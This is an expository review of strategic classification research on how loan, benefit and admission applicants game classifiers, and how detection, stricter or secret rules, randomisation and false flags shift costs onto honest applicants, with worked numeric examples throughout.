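# Imperfect detection of gaming in classifiers and its cost to honest applicants

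## Gaming, detectors and the burden on honest applicants

Lenders, benefit agencies, universities and employers sort many applications with a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects applicants based on their data. The rule uses what the institution can see, such as a declared income or a test score, so applicants who know or guess what counts have a reason to change what it sees. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning that draws heavily on game theory, studies these changes. Many institutions also use a detector, which here means any check, by software or people, that tries to tell falsified applications from true ones. Detectors miss some fakes and flag some honest people, and both mistakes affect how applicants and institutions behave.

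Suppose a bank lends only to people who earn at least $55,000 a year, and a borrower who earns $48,000 applies. If the borrower reports their true income, they won't get the loan. They could get it by submitting a doctored payslip showing $56,000, or by taking a second job that actually raises their income to $56,000, which would take far more effort.

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, describe this choice with two numbers for each applicant, a real feature (true income) and an observed feature (declared income). The two start out equal. Faking raises only the observed feature, while improvement raises both. Ability to repay depends on the real feature, but the bank sees only the observed one.

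Faking is usually easier than improving. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, assign numbers to a similar case. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant, earning the extra income costs 0.8, and inflating the figure costs 0.3. Improving leaves the applicant 0.2 better off and faking 0.7, so a purely self-interested applicant with no chance of getting caught fakes. Real applicants have more mixed motives. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, point out that some people will not lie even where lying is legal and harms nobody.

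Convincing fakes also seem to be getting easier to make. Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) reports a survey of 1,018 Australian borrowers, 18% of whom said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a home-loan application. The survey did not separate people preparing truthful documents from people falsifying them, so the word "fake" in the headline overstates the finding. Karin Verspoor, dean of computing technologies at RMIT University, told the magazine that realistic forgeries no longer require specialist software or design skills.

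### Where faking ends and improvement begins

For cases harder than the payslip, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by cause and effect. Gaming changes the classifier's prediction but not the true outcome that the institution cares about, while improvement changes both. Their example is a software company whose hiring classifier counts contributions to open-source projects. Candidates respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, that is improvement. If good engineers merely tend to contribute, the extra work is gaming, because it raises the candidate's score without increasing their skill. Candidates do the same thing in both cases, so telling gaming from improvement requires knowing whether contributing increases skill.

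Gaming is hard to detect because the institution sees an applicant's results but not how the applicant achieved them. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) illustrates this with a classroom, where a student can raise a test score by studying or by cheating, and the teacher sees only the score.

Some gaming involves no false statement. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) imagine a school that admits pupils partly on the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success in class. Parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Bambauer and Zarsky call this altered conduct and distinguish it from altered input, such as a false income on a tax return. They allow that some cases, such as a fitness tracker strapped to a dog, could count as either.

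Detectors of falsified information can only catch altered input. A document check will find nothing wrong with an attic of unread books, because the books are real. Altered input is the main concern from here on. An "honest applicant" means someone who reports truthfully, and a "qualified applicant" means someone who truly meets the standard; many people are one but not the other.

### The game in its simplest form

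Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game with two moves. The institution first publishes a rule f. An applicant with features x then chooses new features x′ to maximize f(x′) − c(x, x′), where c is the cost of the change. Applicants whom the rule would already accept change nothing. The others make the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted, provided it costs less than acceptance is worth to them. Otherwise, they also change nothing.

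The institution's objective is accuracy, the probability that f(x′) matches the correct decision for the applicant's original features x. Judging applicants on their original features makes sense only if the changes they make don't affect the correct decision. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) identifies this as the classical assumption and relaxes it, so that its model allows both manipulation and real improvement.

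Applicants can make a rule less accurate by responding to it. Suppose a bank scores borrowers from 0 to 100, and everyone above 50 would repay while nobody below 50 would. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 0.1 through steps that don't make repayment more likely. If nobody changed their score, a cutoff of 50 would separate the two groups perfectly. But anyone above 40 can reach the cutoff for less than 1, so the bank also lends to everyone who started between 40 and 50, and they all default.

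If the bank raises the cutoff to 60, people above 50 can still afford to reach it but people below 50 no longer can, so the bank's decisions are perfectly accurate again. However, borrowers between 50 and 60 must now pay to raise their scores, even though they were already qualified.

The same pattern appears less cleanly in trained classifiers. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) reports an experiment on separable data, which a rule could split cleanly if nobody changed their features. A rule that ignores gaming was 62.9% accurate and put very little burden on applicants, while a standard rule that anticipates gaming was 88.4% accurate but put a very high burden on them.

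### Two kinds of error

The classifier and the detector answer different questions, and each can go wrong in two ways.

| | Error that lets someone through | Error that harms someone |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: is this applicant qualified? | Accepts an unqualified applicant | Rejects a qualified applicant |
| Detector: is this application true? | Misses a fake | Flags an honest file |

The literature uses "false positive" for errors in both rows, with nearly opposite meanings. For Couto and colleagues a false positive is an unqualified borrower who gets the loan, which costs the lender money. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) the false positive rate is the chance of flagging an innocent person, who is then the one to suffer. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti use the term both ways in a single paper. Plain descriptions are safer, and for the detector two rates are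 enough: the catch rate d, the share of fakes that it flags, and the false-flag rate f, the share of honest applications that it wrongly flags. (This f is a number, unlike the rule f in the game above.)

A detector can wrongly flag an applicant without changing the lending decision, and a lender can make a bad decision even when the flag is correct. A borrower who would have repaid may still inflate the income on a payslip out of nervousness. Flagging that application is correct, but rejecting it loses the bank a good loan. A truthful applicant who doesn't meet the lending standard would be rejected anyway, but a wrongful flag adds an accusation of fraud.

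### Why most flagged people can be honest

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 5% of the applications are fake. The detector flags 80% of the fake applications and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Honest | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| All | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Of the 875 flagged people, 475 (54%) are honest. The detector is 16 times more likely to flag a fake application than an honest one, but honest applications outnumber fakes 19 to 1. In general, if p is the base rate (the share of all applications that are fake), the share of flagged applications that are fake is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

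Reducing false flags would improve the mix of flagged files more than catching more fakes would. A detector that caught all 500 fakes would still flag 475 honest files, so the mix would barely improve. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would leave 400 fakes and 95 honest files flagged.

The base rate of faking also changes, because applicants respond to the detector. If it deters four-fifths of the fakers, who then report truthfully, 100 fakes remain. The detector catches 80 and flags 495 of the 9,900 honest files, so 86% of its flags are now wrong. A detector that deters well can therefore have a higher share of wrong flags than one that deters nobody, even though an honest applicant's risk of being flagged stays at 5%.

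Published figures for real and proposed systems show the same pattern. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) examines iBorderCtrl, an automated lie detector developed for European Union borders. With a catch rate of 73.66%, a false-flag rate of 24.45% and 5% of travellers lying, only 13.69% of the people it flagged would be liars. Even with a much lower false-flag rate, many flags are wrong when fakes are rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example in which 1% of cases are attacks and a defence against deepfake deception interrupts only 1% of harmless cases. The defence stops 900 of 1,000 attacks and interrupts 990 harmless cases, so slightly less than half of its interventions are right. Whether that is tolerable depends on what an intervention involves. More false alarms can be justified when the intervention is a phone call to confirm a large transfer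 than when it blocks routine calls. The same surely holds for a lender who phones an employer compared with one who refuses the loan.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to flag housing-benefit claims as potentially high risk. Over three years, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The system looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud, so this figure does not isolate how well it detected fraud. In the pilot, two-thirds of the high-risk cases reviewed were receiving the wrong amount, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The share of flags that were correct could have fallen this far without any change in the detector if wrong payments were more common among the claimants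 in the pilot.

### What honest applicants pay, and what the usual measures count

Gaming harms honest applicants in three ways. The first is the extra effort of meeting a higher threshold. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that a firm that expects gaming sets a higher threshold than one that doesn't, and that unqualified people then manipulate less while qualified people manipulate more. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the everyday example of creditworthy people in the United States who open extra credit lines on a schedule to raise their scores.

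Checks also take time, money and documents, even from people who are never suspected of gaming. Couto and colleagues note that institutions may add application requirements to protect their models. A required admissions test can cost an applicant hundreds of dollars, and Milli and colleagues suggest that a university might reasonably drop a test that improves its decisions very little.

Detectors can also wrongly flag honest applicants, who can then face an intrusive review, a delay, a refusal or a penalty meant for fraudsters. Honest applicants can do little to avoid this, since their files were already true.

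Two measures of these costs recur in the research. Social burden, which Milli and colleagues introduced, is the average cost that a qualified applicant must incur to be accepted, or the expected value, over qualified people, of the smallest c(x, x′) that gets them past the rule. It includes this cost even for people who choose not to incur it. The adapting share, which Couto and colleagues call social cost, is the fraction of qualified applicants who incur a cost, however large or small, to exceed a standard they already meet.

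The social burden and the adapting share can move in opposite directions. Suppose the invented bank has three qualified borrowers, with scores of 75, 58 and 52. With the bar at 60, they need to spend 0, 0.2 and 0.8, so the social burden is 0.33, and two of the three adapt. If the bank raises the bar to 65, the costs become 0, 0.7 and 1.3, and the social burden doubles to 0.67. The third borrower now gives up, because acceptance is worth only 1, and the adapting share falls from two-thirds to one-third. A falling adapting share can therefore mean that qualified people have stopped trying.

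Neither measure counts wrongful flags. The borrower with a score of 75 adds nothing to either one, even if the detector flags a genuine payslip and the bank refuses the loan. An institution could adopt a detector with a 5% false-flag rate and keep its bar the same, and its measured social burden would not change. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti count a separate harm for each honest person wrongly flagged, which grows with the severity of the penalty.

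Researchers have proposed four main responses to gaming, which place the burden on different people. An institution can raise the bar or make its rule harder to see, though Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, accuracy gained by raising the bar always increases social burden. Better detection could let lenders keep a moderate bar, as it does in Couto and colleagues' model of lenders and borrowers who adapt to one another over time. Random audits backed by penalties are meant to make faking not worth the risk, without checking every file. Recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could truly change to succeed next time, is meant to make improvement more attractive than gaming.

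## The case for a stricter or less visible rule

A detector with a 5% false-flag rate puts one honest applicant in twenty under suspicion. An institution that instead designs its rule around how applicants will respond needs no inspectors and accuses nobody. Such a rule can also handle parents who fill an attic with unread books, because the school only has to account for how cheap books are, whatever the parents' motives.

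### The advantage of moving first

Hardt and colleagues describe a Stackelberg game, in which the institution commits to a rule and applicants then respond. Because it moves first, the institution can work out how applicants would respond to each possible rule and choose the one that gives the best decisions after they respond.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example. Scores are whole numbers from 1 to 100, and anyone whose true score is 50 or more is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 and each extra point costs a third, so nobody will raise their score by more than two points. A bar of 52 makes every decision correct, just as a bar of 60 did for the bank in the first section. People at 50 can still reach it at a cost of two-thirds, but for people at 49 the cost would equal the full value of acceptance. The table extends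 the example to neighbouring bars, with one applicant at each score.

| Bar | Wrong decisions out of 100 | Whom the rule gets wrong | Total cost for qualified applicants to reach the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 48 and 49 fake their way in | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 49 fakes their way in | 1/3 |
| 52 | 0 | Nobody | 1 |
| 53 | 1 | 50 gives up | 2 |

The best bar is the highest one that a barely qualified applicant would still find it worthwhile to reach. This raises the bar by exactly as many points as a faker would find it worthwhile to gain. To set it, the institution needs to know how much money or effort it takes to gain a point, but not who faked.

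When a rule uses several features, the same reasoning changes their weights. Applicants put their effort into whichever feature buys the most score for the least cost, so a feature that is cheap to fake and counts for a lot is a loophole. If costs are linear, Hardt and colleagues show that the institution loses nothing by weighting each feature in proportion to what it costs to raise. Books at home would then count for very little, even though they do predict success in class. (Audits are one way to let such a feature back into the rule.)

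*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) concludes that an institution makes more accurate decisions if it commits in advance to a flatter rule, one that responds less to the data than would seem best once the data has arrived. The flatter rule helps because the more a decision depends on people's data, the more they manipulate it and the less informative it becomes. The analysis considers only the accuracy of decisions and leaves out the burden of manipulation on applicants.

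Rules of this kind are also practical to compute in many cases. Hardt and colleagues give an algorithm for cases where the cost of a change depends on the price of the new position minus the value of the old one, as with buying extra books. The algorithm learns a nearly optimal rule from a sample of people whose true status is known. It tests candidate bars, works out who in the sample would make the changes needed to reach each one, and keeps the bar with the fewest errors. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

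They also tested their approach on real spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming. They used a rough model of how hard it is for a spammer to change a message. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the model was substantially wrong.

### Why accuracy costs qualified applicants

In symbols, the social burden of a rule f is

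B(f) = E[ min { c(x, x′) : f(x′) = 1 } | y = 1 ],

where y = 1 means that the applicant is qualified. In the table, the burden is the last column divided by 51, the number of qualified applicants. It rises with every step up in the bar, and the theorem that Milli and colleagues prove explains why.

The theorem ranks applicants by the probability that someone with their features is qualified. It assumes that moving down this ranking is free and that moving up costs more the further an applicant moves. The argument has four steps.

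1. Every rule is equivalent to a bar on that probability. Applicants who have to move choose the cheapest position that the rule accepts, which is the accepted position with the lowest probability. Only that position matters.
2. If nobody games, the most accurate bar is τ₀ = 0.5, which accepts anyone more likely than not to be qualified. If people do game, lowering the bar below 0.5 only adds people who are probably unqualified. The most accurate bar, τ\*, is therefore at or above 0.5.
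3. Raising the bar never makes it cheaper for anyone to reach, so the burden never falls.
4. If two bars differ in accuracy, at least one person gets in under the lower bar and not under the higher one. That person's cost of acceptance is strictly greater at the higher bar. Everyone has some chance of being qualified, so the average over qualified people strictly rises too.

Any rule more accurate than τ₀ must therefore have a higher bar and a higher burden. Between τ₀ and τ\*, raising the bar increases both accuracy and burden. Above τ\*, it increases burden without improving accuracy, as with the bar of 53 in the table. The theorem takes the cost of gaming as given, but advocates of detection want to change it.

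Milli and colleagues think that many institutions should settle somewhere between ignoring gaming and setting a very strict rule. For an aid organisation after a natural disaster, a very strict rule would be cruel, because the people in need are the least able to change how they appear. A rule that ignores gaming would waste scarce supplies. They also suggest raising the bar gradually, because people take time to learn how to game a new rule. Self-published romance authors, for instance, used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations.

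### Who carries the burden

Milli and colleagues estimated how the burden would fall in American lending, using 301,536 credit scores rescaled to 0 to 100. Borrowers counted as qualified unless they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. On this scale, lenders typically require a score of 58 for a prime-rate loan. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Assuming that each extra point costs a fixed amount α, the researchers calculated the burden on each group at every possible cutoff. The gap between the groups widened with every increase in the cutoff, and it widened faster when α was larger.

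Raising the bar by one point adds α to the burden on everyone below it and nothing to the burden on people above it. A group's average burden grows by α times the share of its repaying borrowers who are below the bar. Suppose 20% of white borrowers who repay are below the bar, and 40% of Black borrowers who repay (invented figures). The extra point adds 0.2α to the average burden for white borrowers and 0.4α for Black borrowers, so the gap grows by 0.2α.

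The study uses real scores but assumes the cost of raising them. Nobody measured how much effort a point takes, or whether these borrowers ever tried to raise their scores, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The linear model also gives both groups the same cost per point. Milli and colleagues note that this may understate the cost for Black borrowers, because one way to reduce debt is to earn more, and the wage gap suggests that this is harder for them. When Milli and colleagues gave Black borrowers a higher cost per point, the gap between the groups grew even faster.

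*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that unequal costs of gaming lead to wrong decisions even when two groups are equally qualified. Suppose that people in both groups are qualified if their score starts at 50 or above, and that raising it by a point costs 0.05 in group A but 0.1 in group B. If acceptance is worth 1, members of A are willing to add up to 20 points and members of B only up to 10. A bar of 70 would accept all the qualified members of A and no others, and a bar of 60 would do the same for B, but the bank has to use one bar for everyone. At 65, it accepts unqualified members of A who start between 45 and 50 and rejects qualified members of B who start between 50 and 55.

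Hu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the institution's best rule never wrongly rejects anyone from the group with lower costs and never wrongly accepts anyone from the group with higher costs, however the institution weighs the two kinds of error.

Hu and colleagues prove that subsidising the group with higher costs can leave both groups worse off and benefit only the institution. Suppose the same bank minds wrongful rejections more than wrongful acceptances, so it starts with a bar of 60. It then offers to pay half of group B's costs. Both groups can now afford 20 points, so the bank can raise the bar to 70 and make no mistakes. A member of B who starts at 60 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.5. One who starts at 55 used to pay 0.5 and now pays 0.75. Nobody in B is better off, and members of A face a higher bar with no help.

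### When applicants do not calculate perfectly

All of these models assume that applicants know the rule and move exactly as far as they need to. If people did this, scores would pile up at the cutoff, with a gap just below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that American credit scores from 2003 show no such pattern around 620, then a common cutoff for prime loans. This evidence is only suggestive, since lenders also used other cutoffs and other data.

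Better evidence comes from a field experiment in Kenya, in which participants earned a reward if an app guessed that they had a high income. Participants who could see the exact rule tended to change their behaviour in the direction it rewarded, but by widely varying amounts. Those who had only a vague idea of the rule often did not.

An institution that overestimates how well its applicants calculate will set its bar too high. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare a broad class of populations in which nobody spends more on gaming than acceptance is worth and nobody does worse when the bar falls. Among these, a population of perfect calculators calls for the highest bar, so planning for one also leads to the greatest social burden.

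Suppose that three-quarters of the applicants at each score in the table's example never change their scores. The stricter rule is now worse for the bank as well as for its applicants. A bar of 50 produces 0.5 wrong decisions on average, because only a quarter of the people at 48 and 49 fake. A bar of 52 produces 1.5, because it rejects the qualified people at 50 and 51 who don't raise their scores.

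The institution also cannot refit its bar to each year's applicants and wait for it to settle. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if even a small share of people never game, the bar in their one-feature model keeps moving back and forth between the level the institution would set if it ignored gaming and a higher one.

Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, go further and question whether a higher bar is the most accurate rule. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a standard, cheat or do neither, and cheating is easier than complying but only partly imitates it. For a broad class of signals, the best rule has either one cutoff or two. With two cutoffs, the institution accepts only the scores between them or only those outside them. Even without cheating, an institution may classify most accurately by rewarding low scores, because this discourages compliance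 and makes the population easier to classify.

### Keeping the rule secret

An institution can also try to make gaming harder by hiding the rule. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. In Germany, a crowdsourced project collected people's data to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the credit bureau SCHUFA. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to argue that secrecy leads people to guess the rule and game their guess. It defines the price of opacity as the institution's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it. If it is positive, the institution would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

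Small errors in guessing a hidden bar can have large effects, because applicants who raise their scores aim for exactly the score they think they need. Suppose the bank from the first section, where borrowers above 50 would repay and each point costs 0.1, has raised its bar to 60 and kept the number secret. If applicants think the bar is 59, those who start below 59 raise their scores only that far, and the bank rejects every qualified borrower who started between 50 and 60. If they think it is 61, only those who started between 50 and 51 give up, although the others raise their scores one point more than they need to.

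Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy makes an institution less accurate if it changes the outcome for a share of applicants that is more than twice the rule's error rate when public. The changes are all from acceptance to rejection. Each one either creates an error or corrects one, and secrecy cannot correct more errors than the public rule makes. If the public rule gets 5% of people wrong, a secret version that changes more than 10% of outcomes must create more errors than it corrects.

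Secrecy can protect a bar that the bank has not raised, as long as fakers guess too low. If the bank leaves its bar at 50 and applicants think it is 49, the fakers stop at 49 and the bank rejects them all, while qualified borrowers get loans without doing anything. If applicants guess 51 instead, most of the fakers succeed. Once the bank has raised its bar, secrecy can shut out the qualified people who now have to do something to reach it.

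Ghalme and colleagues measured the effect using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, and simulated applicants who learn the rule from other people's results. Keeping a rule designed to resist gaming secret raised its error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants saw few results, and by about four points when they saw 4,096. When applicants saw the fewest results, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom the public version would have accepted. The study judged creditworthiness by Prosper's risk score, not by actual repayment.

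Prosper also had a social network, so the researchers could simulate what each user would learn from their contacts. One user would have got a loan on their true features, but almost all of their contacts had failed to get one. This gave the user a distorted picture of the rule, and they lost the loan by changing their features. Another user went to the trouble of changing features that were already good enough. People with few or unrepresentative contacts lose most from secrecy, even if they are qualified.

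Changing the rule often, so that applicants know only old versions, does not reliably help either. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules, much as students go by previous years' admission cutoffs. Each rule counts for γ times as much as the one that followed it, so when γ is near 1, applicants still give old rules substantial weight. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the institution's mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other cases the factor is the number of different true profiles that people can disguise as the same one. These bounds describe the least favourable sequence of applicants, and a typical year's intake might cause far fewer mistakes.

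### Leaving part of the decision to chance

A randomised rule reduces what an applicant can gain by faking. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, half of the applicants have a feature value of 2 and are qualified, and the other half have a value of 1 and are not. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. No value above 2 exists, so the institution cannot set a higher threshold, and any fixed rule gets half of its decisions wrong. If it instead accepts everyone at 2 and accepts people at 1 half of the time, faking raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.5. That gain is no larger than the cost, so nobody has a reason to fake, and three-quarters of decisions are right.

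Applicants have no reason to fake if their chance of acceptance never rises faster than the cost of changing their features. Braverman and Garg measure a rule by its accuracy minus the costs qualified applicants incur to meet it. For one feature and a natural class of costs, they prove that at least one of the best rules by this measure gives nobody a reason to fake.

The bank that charges nobody for a detector could also use a randomised rule. Its chance of accepting an applicant could rise steadily from 0 at a score of 45 to 1 at a score of 55, an increase of 0.1 per point that matches the cost of gaming. With applicants spread evenly, one per point, this rule produces about 2.5 wrong decisions, compared with 10 for a public bar at 50. A bar at 60 produces none but costs qualified borrowers 5 in total. The randomised rule therefore does best on the combined measure, though half of its wrong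 decisions are rejections of qualified people who were unlucky.

Institutions would find such a rule hard to keep. Once nobody fakes, the bank can trust the scores, and it would make better decisions by dropping the lottery and accepting everyone above 50. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists for every randomised rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one. The law may also require that identical applicants get identical decisions. A rejected borrower can also try other lenders, so the chance of eventually getting a loan depends on how many lenders there are.

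Braverman and Garg suggest using noisier data instead, for example by limiting what the institution may see. A fixed rule applied to noisy scores has much the same effect as a lottery and is harder for the institution to go back on. Noise can also make decisions fairer. In Braverman and Garg's example, two groups are equally qualified but their costs differ moderately. With exact data, the smaller group gets less accurate decisions whether its costs are higher or lower than the other group's. With enough noise, both groups get equally accurate decisions, and for some costs overall accuracy improves too. The example assumes a single feature with a convenient bell-shaped distribution, so it is unknown how often real data would behave this way.

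### What defenders of a stricter rule can reply

In the example with two values, raising the bar fails because the score has a ceiling. Where a signal has no ceiling, and moving further always takes more effort or money, the institution can find a bar that qualified people will make the effort to reach and unqualified people won't. Income has no ceiling, but typing $80,000 on a forged payslip takes no more work than typing $56,000, and if a bigger lie is as easy as a small one, no bar is high enough. Raising the bar works better against altered conduct, such as buying books or opening credit lines, where going further does take more effort or money.

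Defenders can also argue that some burden is justified. Milli and colleagues assume that nothing applicants do makes them more qualified, but they accept that the burden might be tolerable if a rule led unqualified people to improve. If the easiest way to raise a credit score is to pay off debt, some borrowers who would have defaulted become able to repay, and those who were already qualified at least owe less. A stricter rule helps most in cases like this, where improving is easier than faking.

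## The case for better detection

A higher bar does little against forged payslips. People who favour better detection also argue that institutions ask for more than the true standard mainly because they cannot detect fakes, and would have no reason to keep the bar so high if they could.

The bank in the first section raised its bar from 50 to 60 to keep out fakers. Suppose the fakers all use false documents, and the bank acquires a detector that catches every fake and never flags a true file. The bank can then move its bar back to 50 without making any wrong decisions. Qualified borrowers between 50 and 60, who were spending 5 in total to reach the higher bar, now spend nothing.

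Better detection could make a classifier more accurate without adding to the burden on honest applicants. Milli and colleagues' proof that a more accurate bar brings a heavier burden doesn't rule this out, because detection changes how hard it is to game the classifier. A higher bar makes acceptance harder for everyone below it, whereas the risk of getting caught makes it harder only for people who lie, provided that the detector doesn't flag truthful people.

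For the argument to succeed, better detection has to reduce wrongful acceptances at a given bar, and institutions then have to lower the bar.

### Detection with a fixed bar

Barsotti, Koçer and Santos (2022), in *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification*, simulate a bank that judges 100 applicants against a fixed bar. Each applicant has a real value and an observable value between 0 and 1, and the bank sees only the observable one. The bank rejects applicants below the bar and tells them, exactly or vaguely, where it is. They then get one chance to change their values by faking, improving or both.

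The chance of catching a fake depends on its size s, the gap between the observable value and the real one:

P = s^(1/φ)

The number φ measures how effective the detector is. Near 0, it catches almost nothing, and as φ grows without limit it catches everything.

| Effectiveness φ | Chance of catching a fake of size 0.1 | Size 0.3 | Size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
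| 3 | 46% | 67% | 79% |

Rejected applicants choose the combination of faking and improvement that gives them the highest expected utility:

U = (1 − P)·b·A − c_I·i − c_F·s − P·c_D

Here b is the value of acceptance, A is 1 if the applicant expects to meet the acceptance threshold and 0 otherwise, and i is the amount of real improvement. In the middle of five cost scenarios, acceptance is worth 1, a unit of improvement costs 3, a unit of faking costs 1.5, and getting caught costs 4.5.

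Suppose an applicant is 0.1 short of the bar and knows exactly where it is. Improving costs 0.3 and leaves them 0.70 better off. Faking the whole gap leaves them 0.84 better off under a weak detector (φ = 1/3) but only 0.30 under a stronger one (φ = 1), so the stronger detector makes improving the better choice.

Small fakes can still be worthwhile when φ is below 1, because a very small one carries almost no risk. At φ = 0.7, this applicant does best by improving most of the way and faking the last 0.02. With these costs, faking is no longer worthwhile once φ reaches 1. *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (2024) describes a related incentive in a model where fakers are sure to be caught if they present a value above a certain level, so they aim for exactly that level.

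When detection was weak (φ = 1/3), exact feedback led to more wrongful acceptances than vague feedback, on average over 1,000 runs. With exact feedback, applicants just below the bar faked by the amount they needed. With vague feedback, some overestimated the bar and gave up, while others aimed too low and failed again. When detection was effective, exact feedback no longer added wrongful acceptances, on average over 400 runs. A bank with a good detector could therefore publish its bar so that qualified applicants don't have to guess it.

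Barsotti and colleagues also let some applicants copy others. Wrongful acceptances fell as more applicants copied and as they copied more closely. Applicants near the acceptance threshold faked less because they were partly copying people who were too far from it to bother faking. Those far from the threshold faked a little more, but not enough to be accepted.

A follow-up, *The impact of transparency and imitation over complex networks in strategic classification* (Barsotti and Santos, 2026), studies 1,000 applicants connected by social networks. It finds that vaguer feedback can increase wrongful acceptances when people copy the average behaviour of their contacts, especially if they have many contacts. Some applicants overestimate the bar and fake more than they need to, which raises the average that others copy. If people copy their most extreme contact instead, vaguer feedback reduces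 wrongful acceptances. Raising the detection level φ from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced wrongful acceptances overall, and at 0.7 detection mattered more than the shape of the network.

Both simulations assume that bigger lies are easier to catch. That is reasonable when a check compares declared income with what is normal for the job, but less so for a forged payslip, because the quality of the forgery has little to do with the number on it. The formula also gives truthful applicants no chance of being flagged, since their s is 0. Neither simulation can show whether detection would lower the bank's bar, because the bar is fixed in both.

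### Lenders and borrowers who adapt to one another

In Couto and colleagues' model, the bar can move as large populations of lenders and borrowers keep adjusting to one another. Lenders choose between a Medium bar, set at the true standard, and a High bar above it. The model omits a Low bar, which would let everyone in, because it never does better than Medium. Qualified borrowers either leave their application as it is or adapt by spending resources to exceed the standard. Unqualified borrowers either fake or improve.

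In the baseline, moderate lenders cannot detect fakes at all. Each combination leads to one of these outcomes:

| | Qualified, does not adapt | Qualified, adapts | Unqualified, fakes | Unqualified, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lender | Rightly accepted | Rightly accepted | **Wrongly accepted** | Rightly accepted |
| Harsh lender | Wrongly rejected | Rightly accepted | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected |

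To explain the last cell, suppose the true standard is an income of $55,000 and the harsh bar is $65,000. Someone who really raises their income from $48,000 to $56,000 meets the standard, but a harsh lender still turns them down.

A lender gains ρ from each borrower it rightly accepts, loses λ on each one it wrongly accepts, and gets nothing from those it rejects. A loan is worth b to any borrower. Adapting and improving both cost c_I, and faking costs c_F. Couto and colleagues mostly use ρ = 10, λ = 50, b = 50, c_I = 5 and c_F = 1, and assume that half of the borrowers are qualified. That gives the following payoffs, with the lender's first and the borrower's second:

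| | Qualified, does not adapt | Qualified, adapts | Unqualified, fakes | Unqualified, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lender | 10, 50 | 10, 45 | −50, 49 | 10, 45 |
| Harsh lender | 0, 0 | 10, 45 | 0, −1 | 0, −5 |

In this model, a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than its population's average and less common when it earns less. This rule, known as replicator dynamics, comes from evolutionary biology. Here it represents people and firms gradually adopting what has worked for others like them, rather than working out a best response in advance.

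Let m be the share of lenders that are moderate, n the share of qualified borrowers who don't adapt, and z the share of unqualified borrowers who fake. The share of all borrowers who are qualified is p_G, and r is how fast lenders adjust relative to borrowers. The baseline equations are:

dm/dt = r·m(1 − m)·[ρ·p_G·n + ρ(1 − p_G)(1 − z) − λ(1 − p_G)·z]

dn/dt = n(1 − n)·[c_I − b(1 − m)]

dz/dt = z(1 − z)·[c_I − c_F]

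Each bracket is the payoff of one strategy minus the payoff of the alternative. For lenders, it is what a moderate lender earns from qualified people who don't adapt and from people who improve, minus what it loses to fakers. A harsh lender forgoes those earnings and avoids that loss. The factors in front, such as m(1 − m), make change slow when nearly everyone already uses the same strategy.

### What happens when moderate lenders cannot see fakes

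In the equation for faking, the bracketed term is always 4, because moderate lenders accept both fakers and improvers and harsh lenders reject both. Faking therefore gets the same result as improving for 4 less, so it spreads regardless of what the lenders do.

If half of the borrowers are qualified, a moderate lender is sure to earn less than a harsh one once more than a third of unqualified borrowers fake, so more lenders set harsh bars. Once more than a tenth of lenders are harsh, qualified borrowers are better off adapting, which means giving up 5 to avoid the risk of losing a loan worth 50.

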